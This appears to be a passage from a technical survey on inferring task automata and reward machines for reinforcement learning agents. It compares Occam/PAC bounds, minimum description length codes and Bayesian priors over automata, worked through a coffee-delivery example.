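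Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, turned this into an objection to the whole argument. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee that δ and ε express. Herrmann proved a similar theorem for a learner that considers only complex hypotheses. He argues that if the 1987 theorem justified a preference for simplicity, this one would justify a preference for complexity, an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

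Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that such a learner is not well defined in general. There is a shortest description but no longest one, so "the most complex hypotheses" may not exist. They also argue that there is no reason to expect an arbitrary small class to contain the target, whereas a learner that starts with the simplest hypotheses and works upwards will reach the target however complex it is. Counting states has this advantage. If the designer's machine fits the data, the SAT-based search always ends with a consistent machine, but a learner that starts from an arbitrary list of hundred-state machines may find nothing that fits.

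But in their reply, Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede the main point, that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. They also accept that any discrete measure with a lowest value could replace description length, and they call the 1987 paper's remarks on Occam's razor "decorative prose". The convergence proof for JIRP did not depend on counting states either.

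Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a more limited version of the razor. Simplicity here is a property of classes of hypotheses, not of individual ones, and is measured by VC dimension. The argument is that a simple class is a necessary means to a learning guarantee, which doesn't assume that the world is simple.

Sterkenburg adds that the guarantee is always relative to the chosen class. The risk of the learned hypothesis is the error of the best hypothesis in the class plus the amount by which the learned one is worse. A smaller class tightens the bound on the second term but may increase the first. The engineer cannot rely on a theorem to choose the class, because every class does badly on some problems that another class does well on.

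This defence justifies limiting the number of states, but not preferring three states to four when both machines fit. Sterkenburg's 2025 sequel comes closer to justifying that preference, with an argument about nested classes that we can work out for automata. Suppose the engineer will accept up to ten states. Treating all machines over c, o and d with up to ten states as a single class requires 791 traces for the guarantee, whatever machine the learner returns. The engineer can instead divide δ equally among the ten sizes and apply the theorem to each size separately, which adds ln 10 to the numerator, or 23 traces. The guarantee then requires 248 traces if the learner returns a four-state machine and 814 if it returns a ten-state machine.

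So a learner that tries small machines first can need over 500 fewer traces if the task is simple, and needs 23 more if it isn't. Sterkenburg calls this kind of reasoning "luckiness", after a term from the literature on description length. It is the best argument learning theory offers for the fewest-state rule, and it doesn't assume that tasks are simple. But it would work equally well for classes nested by number of edges, or for an order that puts machines with a failure sink first. The engineer who expects broken decorations to matter has reason to use that last order.

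Sterkenburg stresses that the probability 1 − δ in the guarantee describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample. It is not the probability that the particular machine the procedure returns is good.

### When the agent produces its own traces

All these numbers depend on the assumption that traces are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and an agent that learns while it acts violates that assumption. The prefixes of one episode are not independent, so an episode with ten labelled prefixes counts as one draw rather than ten. In JIRP, each new hypothesis changes the policy, which changes the distribution of traces. JIRP also keeps only the traces that contradict its current hypothesis, so 225 traces in its sample are not a random sample of what the agent encounters.

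Keinath-Esmail and Louis remark that the effect of dropping the independence assumption is often hard to assess. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that people act on their beliefs, and their actions can change the distribution from which the evidence came. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on the theory's scope.

In the coffee task, a machine's error can grow sharply when the agent's policy changes. Suppose a randomly wandering agent rarely breaks a decoration before delivering coffee, so a machine that ignores decorations has an error of 1 per cent on the agent's traces. If an agent then trains on that machine, and the shortest route from the coffee to the office crosses a decoration, the trained agent takes this route in every episode and the error rises to 100 per cent. In general, if the new policy makes every trace at most W times as likely as before, the error grows by a factor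 of at most W. This bound is useful only when W is small, but training is meant to make rare successes common, which requires a large W.

Testing the learned machine on new episodes takes less data than enlarging the training sample. Once the learner has chosen a machine and the agent's policy is fixed, the class to check contains only that machine, so ln |H| = 0. If the machine correctly predicts the outcomes of 30 new independent episodes under that policy, the theorem gives the same guarantee, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that required 225 traces for the whole four-state class. The test works for a machine of any size, however the learner found it, but it needs repeating whenever the policy changes.

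### Exact search against heuristics

The bounds describe worst cases, so they do not show whether a fewest-state machine predicts better in practice than one found by a quick heuristic. The usual alternative to exact search is evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), which won a DFA-learning competition in 1997. Like RPNI, it merges states of the prefix tree without guaranteeing a smallest machine, but at each step it picks the merge that the labels support most strongly. Direct comparisons with exact search are scarce, and the two discussed here are bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology.

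Radu (2025) shows in *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning* that exact search does not always need less data than EDSM to find the right machine. For the language containing only the string "a", both succeed with two examples, "a" accepted and the empty string rejected.

Radu also constructs a heuristic that needs only one example to learn the language of strings that repeat "abc", whereas exact search needs at least two. The heuristic starts with the correct machine and abandons it only if an example contradicts it. This is artificial, but it is the extreme case of the engineer's small class, since the learner begins with the answer. For a standard restricted version of EDSM, Radu argues that the smallest sufficient sample is no larger than for exact search. These results concern the most helpful sample possible, and the two methods may compare differently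 on a random sample.

*Chaining Heuristic and Exact Methods for DFA Identification* (Chirov, 2025) compared predictions on data from STAMINA, a competition in which the hidden machines had about 50 states and imitated software behaviour. It ran EDSM on 20 of the 100 training sets, either to the end or only part of the way, in which case a SAT solver then minimised what remained. The hybrid found machines that were smaller by an average of 1.4 states on the densest data and 3.4 on the sparsest. It does not guarantee the smallest machine, because the solver must keep the states that EDSM has already fixed.

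Prediction hardly changed. Chirov scored each machine by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on accepted traces and its accuracy on rejected traces. Across the four levels of data density, the hybrid's average score ranged from 0.6 percentage points below EDSM's to 2.2 above it, with no consistent trend. The theorem gives little reason to expect a larger difference, because with five symbols, going from 50 states to 47 reduces ln |H| by only about 7 per cent. Removing one state from a four-state machine reduces it by more than a third, so the result may not hold for small task automata, and neither thesis includes experiments on them.

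Ties and the solver's choices can change the score considerably. The SAT solver ran in parallel and could return different machines for the same input. On one of Chirov's datasets, the original run scored 44 per cent and three repetitions scored 53, 50 and 54, a wider spread than any of the average differences between the hybrid and EDSM.

Heule and Verwer's DFASAT, which won STAMINA, also combined EDSM with a SAT solver, and according to Chirov it was far more accurate than EDSM alone. But it added several other techniques, including a merging rule designed for software, so its success is not evidence that small size by itself improves accuracy. The data were so sparse that no single machine was likely to match the target, so instead of relying on one smallest machine, DFASAT generated many good solutions and accepted a trace if at least a tenth of them accepted it.

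## The case for the shortest total description

Most of the learners described so far require a perfect fit and then compare the remaining machines by size. The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures both size and fit in bits. An MDL learner adds the number of bits needed to describe the machine to the number needed to describe the data with the machine's help, and picks the machine with the smallest total. It can therefore leave a few traces unexplained if explaining them would add more bits to the machine's description than it would save in the data's.

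### Code lengths and two-part codes

A code assigns a string of bits to each object we might want to describe. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses only prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each codeword ends without separators. For example, writing c as 0, o as 10 and d as 11 gives a prefix code in which "co" is 010. The codeword lengths L in any prefix code satisfy the Kraft inequality, Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1, so giving one machine a shorter codeword leaves less room for short codewords for the others. The inequality also lets us treat code lengths as prior odds, which we discuss in the next section.

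The learner has to fix the code before seeing the data, as with the class of machines in the Occam theorem. A short description is then unlikely to arise by chance. Grünwald shows that if fair coin tosses generated the data, the probability of saving more than k bits is below 2^(−k). For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million.

A two-part code first describes a hypothesis H and then describes the data D with the help of H, for a total of

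L(H) + L(D | H).

If H gives the data probability P, the second part takes −log P bits, where log is to base 2 throughout this section. Its length is zero when P is 1, grows as P falls, and is infinite when P is 0.

### The price of a state

Adriaans and Vitányi, in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, give a code for a DFA with q states and s symbols. It names a destination for each of the qs transitions, at log q bits each. The start state takes another log q bits. So do the accepting states, because the code numbers them last and only has to record where they begin. The numbers q and s must also be written so that a reader can tell where they end. The total is about

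(qs + 4) log q + 2 log s bits.

With the three coffee symbols, one state costs 3.2 bits, two cost 13.2, three cost 23.8 and four cost 35.2.

Suppose the traces are given, so that only their labels need describing, and the labels contain no errors. A consistent machine then determines every label, so the second part of the description has zero length, while an inconsistent machine gives an infinite total length. The rule therefore selects the consistent machine with the shortest description in the chosen code. In this code, a machine's description length depends only on the number of states and symbols, so the rule selects a consistent machine with the fewest states. The 1,458 three-state machines that fit the first coffee sample tie at 23.8 bits, and the designer's machine takes 11.4 bits more. A code that used fewer bits for sink states or self-loops would rank the machines differently.

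### Exceptions and the second broken decoration

If some labels may be wrong, the learner can keep a machine that disagrees with some labels and list the exceptions. If the machine disagrees with the labels of k of the m traces, stating k takes log(m + 1) bits and identifying those traces takes log C(m, k) bits, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from m.

On the first coffee sample, this learner picks a trivial one-state machine, which gives all four traces the same label, so the learner has to list "co" as an exception. The total is 3.2 + 2.3 + 2 = 7.5 bits, compared with 26.1 bits for a three-state machine with no exceptions, so four labels are too few to justify the extra states needed to keep track of the coffee.

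Suppose the best three-state machine for a sample of 100 traces is the copy of the designer's machine that ignores decorations. If the sample contains one failed delivery after a broken decoration, listing that trace as an exception takes 6.6 bits. Adding a fourth state takes 11.4 bits, so the learner keeps the three-state machine and treats the failure as noise. If there are two such traces, listing them takes 12.3 bits, so the learner switches to the designer's four-state machine.

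Tolerating errors means that rare failures need more evidence. If one trace in a hundred shows this failure, it takes 473 traces to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it twice, compared with 299 to see it once. For a costly or dangerous failure, that delay could matter more than a slightly larger machine.

A two-part code also ensures that the search ends when faulty sensors have made the sample contradictory. Because the code allows exceptions, every machine has a finite total length, and the learner can ignore any machine whose table alone is longer than the best total so far. In the sample of 100 traces, the designer's machine has a total of 41.8 bits, including 6.7 bits for the number of exceptions. A five-state table alone takes 47.3 bits, so the search can end at four states.

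### When the sample contains only successes

If every trace in the sample is a success, the smallest consistent machine is the one that accepts everything. The two-part code of Adriaans and Vitányi avoids this by describing the traces instead of their labels. Suppose the sample consists of d different traces of length n, and the machine accepts l traces of that length. Given the machine, stating n takes 2 log n bits, whichever machine is used. Specifying which d of the l accepted traces are in the sample takes another log C(l, d) bits, so the sample takes more bits to describe when the machine accepts more traces of that length.

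Suppose every episode of the coffee task runs for exactly five events, even after a delivery, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible traces. The table gives total description lengths, excluding the bits for n, after 5 and after 15 different successes.

| Machine | Bits for the machine | Traces accepted | Total, 5 successes | Total, 15 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts everything | 3.2 | 243 | 35.8 | 81.2 |
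| ignores decorations | 23.8 | 131 | 51.9 | 87.8 |
| designer's machine | 35.2 | 58 | 57.3 | 79.9 |

Each success takes about two fewer bits to describe with the designer's machine than with the machine that accepts everything. After 15 successes, these savings offset the designer's larger table. At the other extreme, a prefix tree that accepts only those 15 traces needs no data part, but it has at least 25 states and takes at least 370 bits. The two-part code thus penalises both extremes, even though both fit the sample of successes.

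Another four-state machine could have a shorter total description than the designer's. All four-state machines take 35.2 bits to encode, so the total would be shorter for any that accepts all 15 successes but fewer than 58 traces overall. When two machines are equally large, the data part is always shorter for the stricter one, whether or not the designer would have rejected the traces that only the other machine accepts.

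How the successes were chosen also matters, because counting the possible samples treats all accepted traces as equally likely, whereas a trained agent repeats a few short routes. Chris Wallace and Michael Georgeff avoided this assumption when they applied a closely related principle, minimum message length, to automata in the 1980s. Their automata attach probabilities to transitions, so frequent symbols get short codewords and a common route takes few bits to describe. Wallace and David Boulton had introduced minimum message length in 1968, ten years before Jorma Rissanen's first paper on MDL.

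### A shorter code can mean a worse fit

A learner rarely examines every machine. It usually moves from one candidate to another as long as the total description length falls. Adriaans and Vitányi use an example about parity to show that such a step does not always improve the model.

There are 512 ten-bit strings with an even number of ones. If a sample contains half of them, a prefix tree that accepts only the sampled strings has at least 511 states and takes more than 9,200 bits to describe. A two-state machine that tracks whether the number of ones is even takes 10 bits, and picking out the 256 sampled strings from the 512 takes another log C(512, 256), or about 507 bits. The description using the parity machine is therefore around 8,700 bits shorter.

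Whether the parity machine fits better depends on which half of the strings the sample contains. Adriaans and Vitányi measure fit by randomness deficiency, which is the length of the data part minus the length of the shortest program that produces the sample when given the machine. A deficiency near zero means the sample looks like a typical selection from the strings the machine accepts, while a large one means the sample has a pattern the machine doesn't capture.

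In the random case, someone picks the 256 strings at random. No program can describe them in much less than the 507 bits of the data part, so the deficiency is near zero. In the regular case, the sample is the first half of the even-parity strings in dictionary order. These are the ones that begin with 0, so a very short program produces them. The table compares the machines, ignoring small constants and the bits for n.

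| Machine | Bits for the machine | Bits for the data | Deficiency, regular half | Deficiency, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorising tree | over 9,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| accepts everything | 2 | 826 | 826 | 318 |
| parity machine | 10 | 507 | 507 | 0 |

On the regular half, the learner that moves from the tree to the parity machine gets a much shorter code and a much worse fit. But a four-state machine that also checks the first bit gives an even shorter description of that half. It takes 26 bits to describe and accepts exactly the 256 strings, so no further bits are needed to specify them. This agrees with Adriaans and Vitányi's general result that the model with the shortest total description has almost the best possible fit, although the models a learner passes through on the way there may not.

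They also prove that a step does improve the fit if it saves more bits than the first model's excess length plus a margin of 10 log log C(2^n, d). The excess length is the number of bits by which the model's description is longer than the shortest program for it. The step from the tree for the regular half doesn't meet this condition. A short program can generate the whole tree, so nearly all of its 9,200 bits are excess, and the saving is only 8,700. The step from the machine that accepts everything to the parity machine meets the condition, because the first machine has at most 2 bits of excess, the margin is about 97 bits, and the saving is 311. On the regular half, this step reduces the deficiency from 826 to 507.

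No algorithm can compute the excess in general, because none can find the shortest program for every object. For a small automaton, though, the excess cannot be larger than the machine's own description, which is 35.2 bits for four states and three symbols. A learner that starts with small machines and works up can therefore meet the condition much more easily than one that starts with a prefix tree and merges its states, as EDSM does. Adriaans and Vitányi add that such merging algorithms rely on heuristics instead of estimating the data part. They accept the considerable evidence that these methods work on real data, and attribute this to special properties of the languages or data.

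### Noisy rewards

The same trade-off between size and fit arises for reward machines when rewards fluctuate. Corazza and colleagues study stochastic rewards using a task called Mining, in which an agent fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and takes it to a market where prices vary. A learner that demands an exact fit can fail in two ways. If the same sequence of symbols yields a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1.02 in another, no ordinary reward machine fits both. If the two rewards follow different sequences, some machine fits both, but only by using its states to record random price changes.

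A stochastic reward machine has a probability distribution on each transition in place of a fixed reward. The learner is given a bound ε on the noise, equal to half the width of the widest reward range, and counts a machine as consistent if every observed reward lies within ε of the mean on its transition. A constraint solver finds the smallest consistent machine. When a new trace contradicts the current machine, the learner first tries to repair it by shifting the mean rewards, and looks for new transitions only if that fails. It then resets each mean to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards observed on that transition.

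This method sets a threshold instead of adding two code lengths, but the two rules agree in one special case, when the noise is uniform over a range of width 2ε. Every reward within that range then takes the same number of bits to encode, and a reward outside it has infinite code length. All machines within the tolerance therefore have equally long data parts, so both rules choose the one whose table takes the fewest bits.

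A wide tolerance can hide a real distinction. Suppose the reward for delivering coffee is between 0.8 and 1.2, but always exactly 0.9 if the agent has broken a decoration. Since 0.9 is also a plausible reward for a clean delivery, the smallest machine that fits the data within the tolerance doesn't distinguish the two cases. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that two reward distributions have the same mean whenever one interval of width 2ε covers both their ranges.

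In the experiments, JIRP, the exact learner of Xu and colleagues, kept inferring larger machines on Mining until it ran out of time. Another method replayed each contradictory episode and averaged its rewards before inferring a machine. With 20 replays, this worked on Mining, though more slowly than the stochastic method. On a farming task called Harvest, where the same sequence of events rarely recurs, the averaging method got stuck trying to collect even five samples. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

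### Noisy event detectors

The symbols can be wrong too. Suppose a coffee sensor gives the right reading 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee, and 2 of the 108 squares in the office have coffee. Parac and colleagues calculate that a positive reading is then correct only 65 per cent of the time, because the many squares without coffee produce false positives. A learner that treated every reading as correct would build states for events that never happened.

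*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) turns this uncertainty into weighted examples for ILASP, the rule learner that ISA also uses. Its method, Prob-IRM, calculates the probability of each event at each step and samples several possible traces from these probabilities. Each sampled trace becomes an example with a penalty, and identical traces merge into one example with a larger penalty. ILASP then minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties of the examples they do not cover. Traces that result from a rare sensor error tend to have small penalties, so leaving them uncovered adds little to this total.

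The sum resembles a two-part code, except that its two terms have different units, whereas in a two-part code one bit of machine description always counts as much as one bit of data. In Prob-IRM, the programmer sets the relative weight of the two terms by choosing a penalty budget, the total penalty shared among all the examples. In the 2026 successor, Parac and colleagues varied this budget on a task that requires both coffee and mail. With budgets of 100 and 200, the learned machines were too compact to solve the task reliably. Larger budgets gave better but more variable results, and the researchers chose 3,200.

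A rough calculation shows why small budgets fail. In this experiment, an edge adds 2 units to the total description length and each condition on it adds 1, so a new edge with one condition adds 3. Prob-IRM balances the penalties of goal, dead-end and incomplete traces, so each class gets about a third of the budget. Under a budget of 200, ignoring a type of trace that makes up 1 per cent of its class adds a penalty of only about 0.7, so ILASP gets a shorter total by ignoring it than by adding the edge. Under a budget of 3,200, the penalty is about 11, so adding the edge gives the shorter total.

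A fixed budget also behaves differently from a two-part code as data accumulate. In a two-part code, a recurring exception adds bits each time, so giving any real pattern its own states eventually shortens the total description. Under a fixed budget, new traces reduce the penalties for ignoring old ones. Parac and colleagues show that the learner may then never settle on one machine. In their example, the agent may visit either A or B, the budget is 10 and each edge adds a penalty of 6. If half of the traces go to each place, ignoring one place adds a penalty of only 5, so the learner keeps a machine with a single edge. It can then alternate forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. The convergence proofs for JIRP and ISA exclude such cycles because those learners must fit every trace they keep. Parac and colleagues consider endless cycling unlikely in practice,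 since each switch takes exponentially more traces than the last.

Finite penalties also rule out the usual search by number of states. A learner that adds states only when it finds no solution would stop too early, because a small machine can always leave the difficult examples uncovered. Prob-IRM instead allows up to ten states from the start, and the number ILASP uses depends on the score. Since this scoring may also lead ILASP to treat rare but valid traces as noise, the 2026 version generates extra examples from the previous machine to help preserve what was already learned.

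### Does compression imply generalisation?

For automata with noise-free labels, a short description does come with a guarantee about new traces. The Occam theorem of Blumer and colleagues divides its permitted failure probability δ equally among all machines in a class. A code allows an unequal division, in which machine H gets a share of δ · 2^(−L(H)), and by the Kraft inequality the shares add up to at most δ. If the learner returns a consistent machine H, its error is then at most ε provided that

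m ≥ (L(H) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the code of Adriaans and Vitányi gives 195 traces for a three-state machine and 274 for a four-state machine. Like the original theorem, this version holds for any code fixed in advance, so it does not justify choosing one code over another. Grünwald instead defends preferring short descriptions as a good strategy for small samples, even when the world is complex.

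Neural networks are a harder case because there is no obvious short code for millions of weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use a prequential code, which encodes the labels without describing the model directly. The network predicts each block of labels after training only on the earlier blocks, and the code length is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels using those predictions. Subtracting the code length of the same labels under the fully trained network gives the regret. Yang and colleagues prove that when the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its weights, and they derive a generalisation bound from this result. On the image-classification datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret had a correlation of over 0.9 with the generalisation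 gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data.

A prequential code could in principle score a learner of task automata without a code for machines. The learner would predict each label from the machine inferred so far, allowing some probability of error so that a single mistake would not add infinitely many bits to the total. But several machines would usually fit the earlier traces, so the learner would still need a tie-breaker to choose which one makes the next prediction.

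## The case for a prior over automata

A Bayesian learner can give each machine that fits the data a probability instead of choosing one. It multiplies each machine's prior probability by the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if that machine were the right one. It then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

If the labels contain no errors, their likelihood is 1 for a machine consistent with them and 0 for any other. The data can then only eliminate machines, and the prior alone determines the relative odds of those that remain. Its probabilities break the tie, and an engineer can inspect and dispute them.

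### From bits to odds

By the Kraft inequality, any prefix code for machines can serve as a prior that assigns probability 2^(−L) to a machine whose codeword has L bits. The machine with the shortest codeword is then the most probable. For the coffee task, the code of Adriaans and Vitányi uses 11.4 more bits for a four-state machine than for a three-state machine. Any three-state machine is therefore about 2,700 times as probable as any four-state machine.

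The odds between sizes are much closer than the odds between individual machines, because there are many more machines with four states than with three. The probabilities of all descriptions with q states add up to a total proportional to 1/q², which favours three states over four by only 16 to 9. The prior therefore strongly favours three states when a learner returns the single most probable machine, but only weakly when the learner estimates how many states the task needs.

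### What the first sample says about size

A prior that treats all machines equally needs a limit on size, since no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many machines. With a limit of four states, it strongly favours large machines, because four-state tables over c, o and d outnumber three-state ones by 1,705 to 1. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) uses a uniform baseline over transition structures with at most three states. Such a limit is a strong assumption, because no amount of data can raise a larger machine's probability above zero.

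The engineer can instead give each size a probability and divide it equally among the machines of that size. The Bayes factor then measures the sample's evidence for one size over another. It is the probability that a random machine of the first size fits the sample, divided by the same probability for the second size.

To fit the first coffee sample, a machine must send c from the start to a different state, the coffee state. Otherwise "co", which the sample labels as accepted, and "o", which it labels as rejected, would end in the same state. With three states, this has probability 2/3. The machine must also send o from the start to either the start or the coffee state (2/3), and from the coffee state to the third state (1/3). All three states need the right labels (1/8). The product of these probabilities is 4/216.

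With four states, "o" can share a state with the empty trace or "c", which contributes 24/1024, or have its own state, which contributes 6/1024. The total is 30/1024, so the data favour four states over three by 1.58 to 1, and any preference for three has to come from the prior.

| Prior | Odds of three states to four, before the data | After the first sample |
|---|---|---|
| equal for every machine with up to four states | 1 to 1,705 | 1 to 2,697 |
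| equal for each size | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1.58 |
| halved with each added state | 2 to 1 | 1.26 to 1 |
| divided by ten with each added state | 10 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |

Even under the halving prior, with no limit on the automaton's size, three states have a posterior probability of only 35 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for four and 37 per cent for more than four.

Bayesian inference often penalises large models automatically, but four traces are too few for that to happen here. A very large random machine sends different traces to different states with independent labels, so it fits m different traces with a probability of about 2^(−m). For four traces this is 1/16, which is higher than the probability for machines with three or four states. But if some machine that needs three states fits the sample, then at least 2 of the 157,464 three-state tables fit it, that machine and a copy with renumbered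 states. Once the sample contains 17 different traces, 2^(−m) is smaller than that fraction, and the data favour three states over very large machines.

The posterior also shows how little the learner knows about particular traces. Among the machines that fit, 63 per cent of those with three states and 57 per cent of those with four accept "dco", the delivery after a broken decoration. A learner that averages over both sizes would report that "dco" is slightly more likely than not to succeed, whereas a learner that returns one machine would either accept or reject it.

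### Priors on structure

A prior can also depend on a machine's transitions. Suppose self-loops take no bits and every other transition is encoded by its source, symbol and destination, which takes 4.8 bits in a three-state machine and 5.6 in a four-state one. The designer's four-state machine has four such transitions, which take 22.3 bits in total. Of the 1,458 three-state machines that fit the first sample, 1,152 have at least six, which take 28.5 bits or more, so the designer's machine is more probable than most of these smaller machines. But the copy that ignores decorations has only two, which take 9.5 bits, so it is far more probable than the designer's machine.

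To overcome that advantage, the engineer has to build an assumption about failure into the prior. Suppose half of the prior goes to the 256 four-state machines described earlier, in which a broken decoration leads from either progress state to a failure sink, and the other half goes to all three-state machines. Twelve of the 256 (4.7 per cent) fit the first sample, compared with 1.9 per cent of the three-state machines. The posterior probability of the engineer's four-state machines rises to 72 per cent, and the probability that "dco" succeeds drops to 18 per cent. If the engineer is wrong about decorations, a single accepted "dco" eliminates all 256 machines.

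### Learning from what an agent avoids

So far the likelihood has only eliminated machines. It can do more when the data show how a competent agent behaves, because a detour is evidence about what the agent is trying to avoid. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, use this evidence to infer a DFA from one or two unlabelled demonstrations. Their method, DISS, minimises an energy

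U = size + θ · surprise,

where size is the number of bits in the DFA's description and θ sets the weight of the surprise. Their code lists only the transitions that are not self-loops, along with the number of states and the accepting states. The posterior probability of a DFA is proportional to e^(−U), so each extra bit divides its prior by about 2.7, a steeper penalty than the factor of 2 in a prior of 2^(−L).

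The surprise is −ln of the probability that an agent pursuing the task would produce the demonstrations. To calculate it, DISS assumes that the agent is as random as its success rate allows. DISS assigns a finished path the value λ if it satisfies the task and 0 otherwise, then works backwards to calculate a value Q for every action. The agent takes each action with probability proportional to e^Q. In the experiments λ was 10, so the agent rarely chose an action that ruined the task but had no preference among equally safe actions.

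Testing every DFA this way would take too long, so DISS turns the problem into a series of ordinary DFA-learning problems:

1. Draw a DFA that is consistent with a list of labelled paths, which is empty at first. A SAT solver finds the 20 smallest, and smaller ones have a higher chance of selection.
2. Work out how an agent with that task would act, and calculate how the surprise would change if leaving the demonstrated path at each point became more or less valuable.
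3. Pick a point where the effect is large, draw a path that leaves the demonstration there, and add it to the list with its label reversed. An attractive route that the agent passed up becomes a failure. A possible outcome of an action that the agent did choose can become a success.
4. Accept or reject the new DFA by simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a higher energy to avoid getting stuck. Every ten rounds, return to one of the best lists so far.

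The experiments used an 8 by 8 grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles, where wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32. The task is to recharge without touching lava, and to dry off first if wet. In one demonstration, the agent slips into the water and visits a drying tile before heading for the charger. This detour would be surprising if the task were only to avoid lava and recharge, so DISS marks the direct route from water to charger as a failure. The next DFA then has to record whether the agent is wet.

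The "monolithic" experiment gave DISS two complete demonstrations and allowed any DFA over the four tile colours. The "incremental" experiment gave it one unfinished demonstration and allowed only DFAs that already required recharging and avoiding lava. Both removed blank tiles and merged repeated colours, which favours automata that don't count.

DISS found DFAs with much lower energy than two baselines did, one that listed DFAs in order of size and one that picked the points of departure at random. In the incremental experiment, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable DFA. Its runs took 542 and 353 seconds, compared with 617 and 820 seconds for listing by size.

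In both experiments, the most probable DFA included the drying rule. In the monolithic experiment, it also sent lava to a sink state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this impressive because their size-based sampler needs "quite a number of negative examples" to produce a sink. A sink adds a state and the transitions into it, so the conjectured failures must first rule out simpler DFAs that send lava elsewhere. The energy fell sharply when DISS found the sink, after about 15 rounds. In the incremental experiment, the lava rule came from the restriction on allowed DFAs.

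The learned DFAs still differed from the true one, mainly in what they accepted after a visit to one kind of tile. On this map, with a 15-step planning horizon, one such tile was effectively a dead end, so many alternative DFAs had exactly the same energy. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. If two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in a given place, only a strong prior or other information can distinguish them.

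In the coffee task, detours can provide evidence for the designer's machine without any decoration breaking, but only if the agent already knows the task. Suppose every demonstration includes one choice between a route over the decoration and an equally good route around it, and the agent always goes around. The copy that ignores decorations gives this choice a probability of one half, while the designer's machine gives it a probability of almost one, which reduces surprise by about 0.69 units per demonstration. The designer's machine takes 12.8 more bits to describe its transitions than the copy does, so with θ = 1 it needs at least 19 demonstrations to make up the difference.

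An earlier method from the same group shows why the size prior is essential here. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gave all specifications equal prior probability, except those that the demonstrator satisfied less often than random actions would. If every demonstration succeeds, the most probable specification is the one that random actions are least likely to satisfy. This picks out a demanding task when the candidates are a list of sensible ones, but if every possible DFA were a candidate, it would pick one that accepts only the demonstrations. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) made the prior an explicit part of the problem, and DISS bases that prior on description length.

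Later results on the same gridworld are less favourable to a prior on size alone. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combined DISS with a language model that answers questions about whether particular traces satisfy a task described in words. Runs without these questions, which amount to the original DISS, never reached an energy as low as the true DFA's within the allowed rounds. Runs with more questions generally ended at lower energies, and many found exactly the right DFA. The description did not replace the demonstrations, since finding a good DFA took 5 to 15 rounds even when the description contained all three rules.

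### Templates for tasks

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues assigned probability only to tasks that fit a template, rather than to all automata. They wrote tasks in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold over time. A task in their template combines three kinds of clause: something must always hold, a subtask must eventually happen, or one subtask must not happen before another.

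Their prior favours longer formulas, because it includes each candidate "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8. If "never break a decoration" is a candidate, the odds before any data are 4 to 1 that it belongs to the task. The likelihood also favours longer formulas, since each demonstration that satisfies two formulas counts twice as much for the one with an extra clause. An alternative likelihood without this bonus did worse, because it favoured simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but that captured little of the task.

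Shah and colleagues compared three priors over the order of subtasks: a single chain containing every subtask, a set of separate chains, and a forest, in which a subtask can precede several branches. In a simulated task with five places to visit, three of them in a fixed order, the true formula was among the top five candidates under both the separate-chains and forest priors after 10 or more demonstrations. The single-chain prior could not represent that task.

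The researchers also recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. With the prior on sets of chains, the learner identified the true rules. With the forest prior, it added a rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. The task did not require that order, but people had followed it in all but four demonstrations.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to failed demonstrations and compared the priors further. When the task was to visit four places in a fixed order, the forest prior came closer to the true task with few demonstrations, because it favours long chains. But with more data, the prior on sets of chains recovered the exact task, while the forest prior had not done so after 30 demonstrations.

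Templates can also exclude the right answer. With coffee and office visits as the subtasks, the template cannot express the designer's coffee task. If it requires both visits in any order, it accepts "oc", where the agent never delivers the coffee. If it also forbids visiting the office before getting the coffee, it rejects "oco", where the agent passes through the office before fetching and delivering the coffee. The engineer would have to define "coffee delivered" as an event, which moves part of the automaton's memory into the labelling function.

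### Priors with no limit on states

In 2010, Pfau, Bartlett and Wood, in *Probabilistic Deterministic Infinite Automata*, defined a prior that favours few states without setting a maximum. Their automata predict the next symbol instead of accepting or rejecting, but the prior on transitions would work for a DFA too. It fills in the table one entry at a time, and the more often a symbol already leads to a state, the more probable it is that the same symbol leads there again. In the version with n states, a new entry for a symbol leads to state i with probability

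(α · μᵢ + vᵢ) / (α + v),

where vᵢ counts the symbol's existing entries that lead to state i, v counts all its existing entries, μᵢ is the state's general popularity, and α controls how much that popularity matters. In the version without a limit, unused states always keep some probability.

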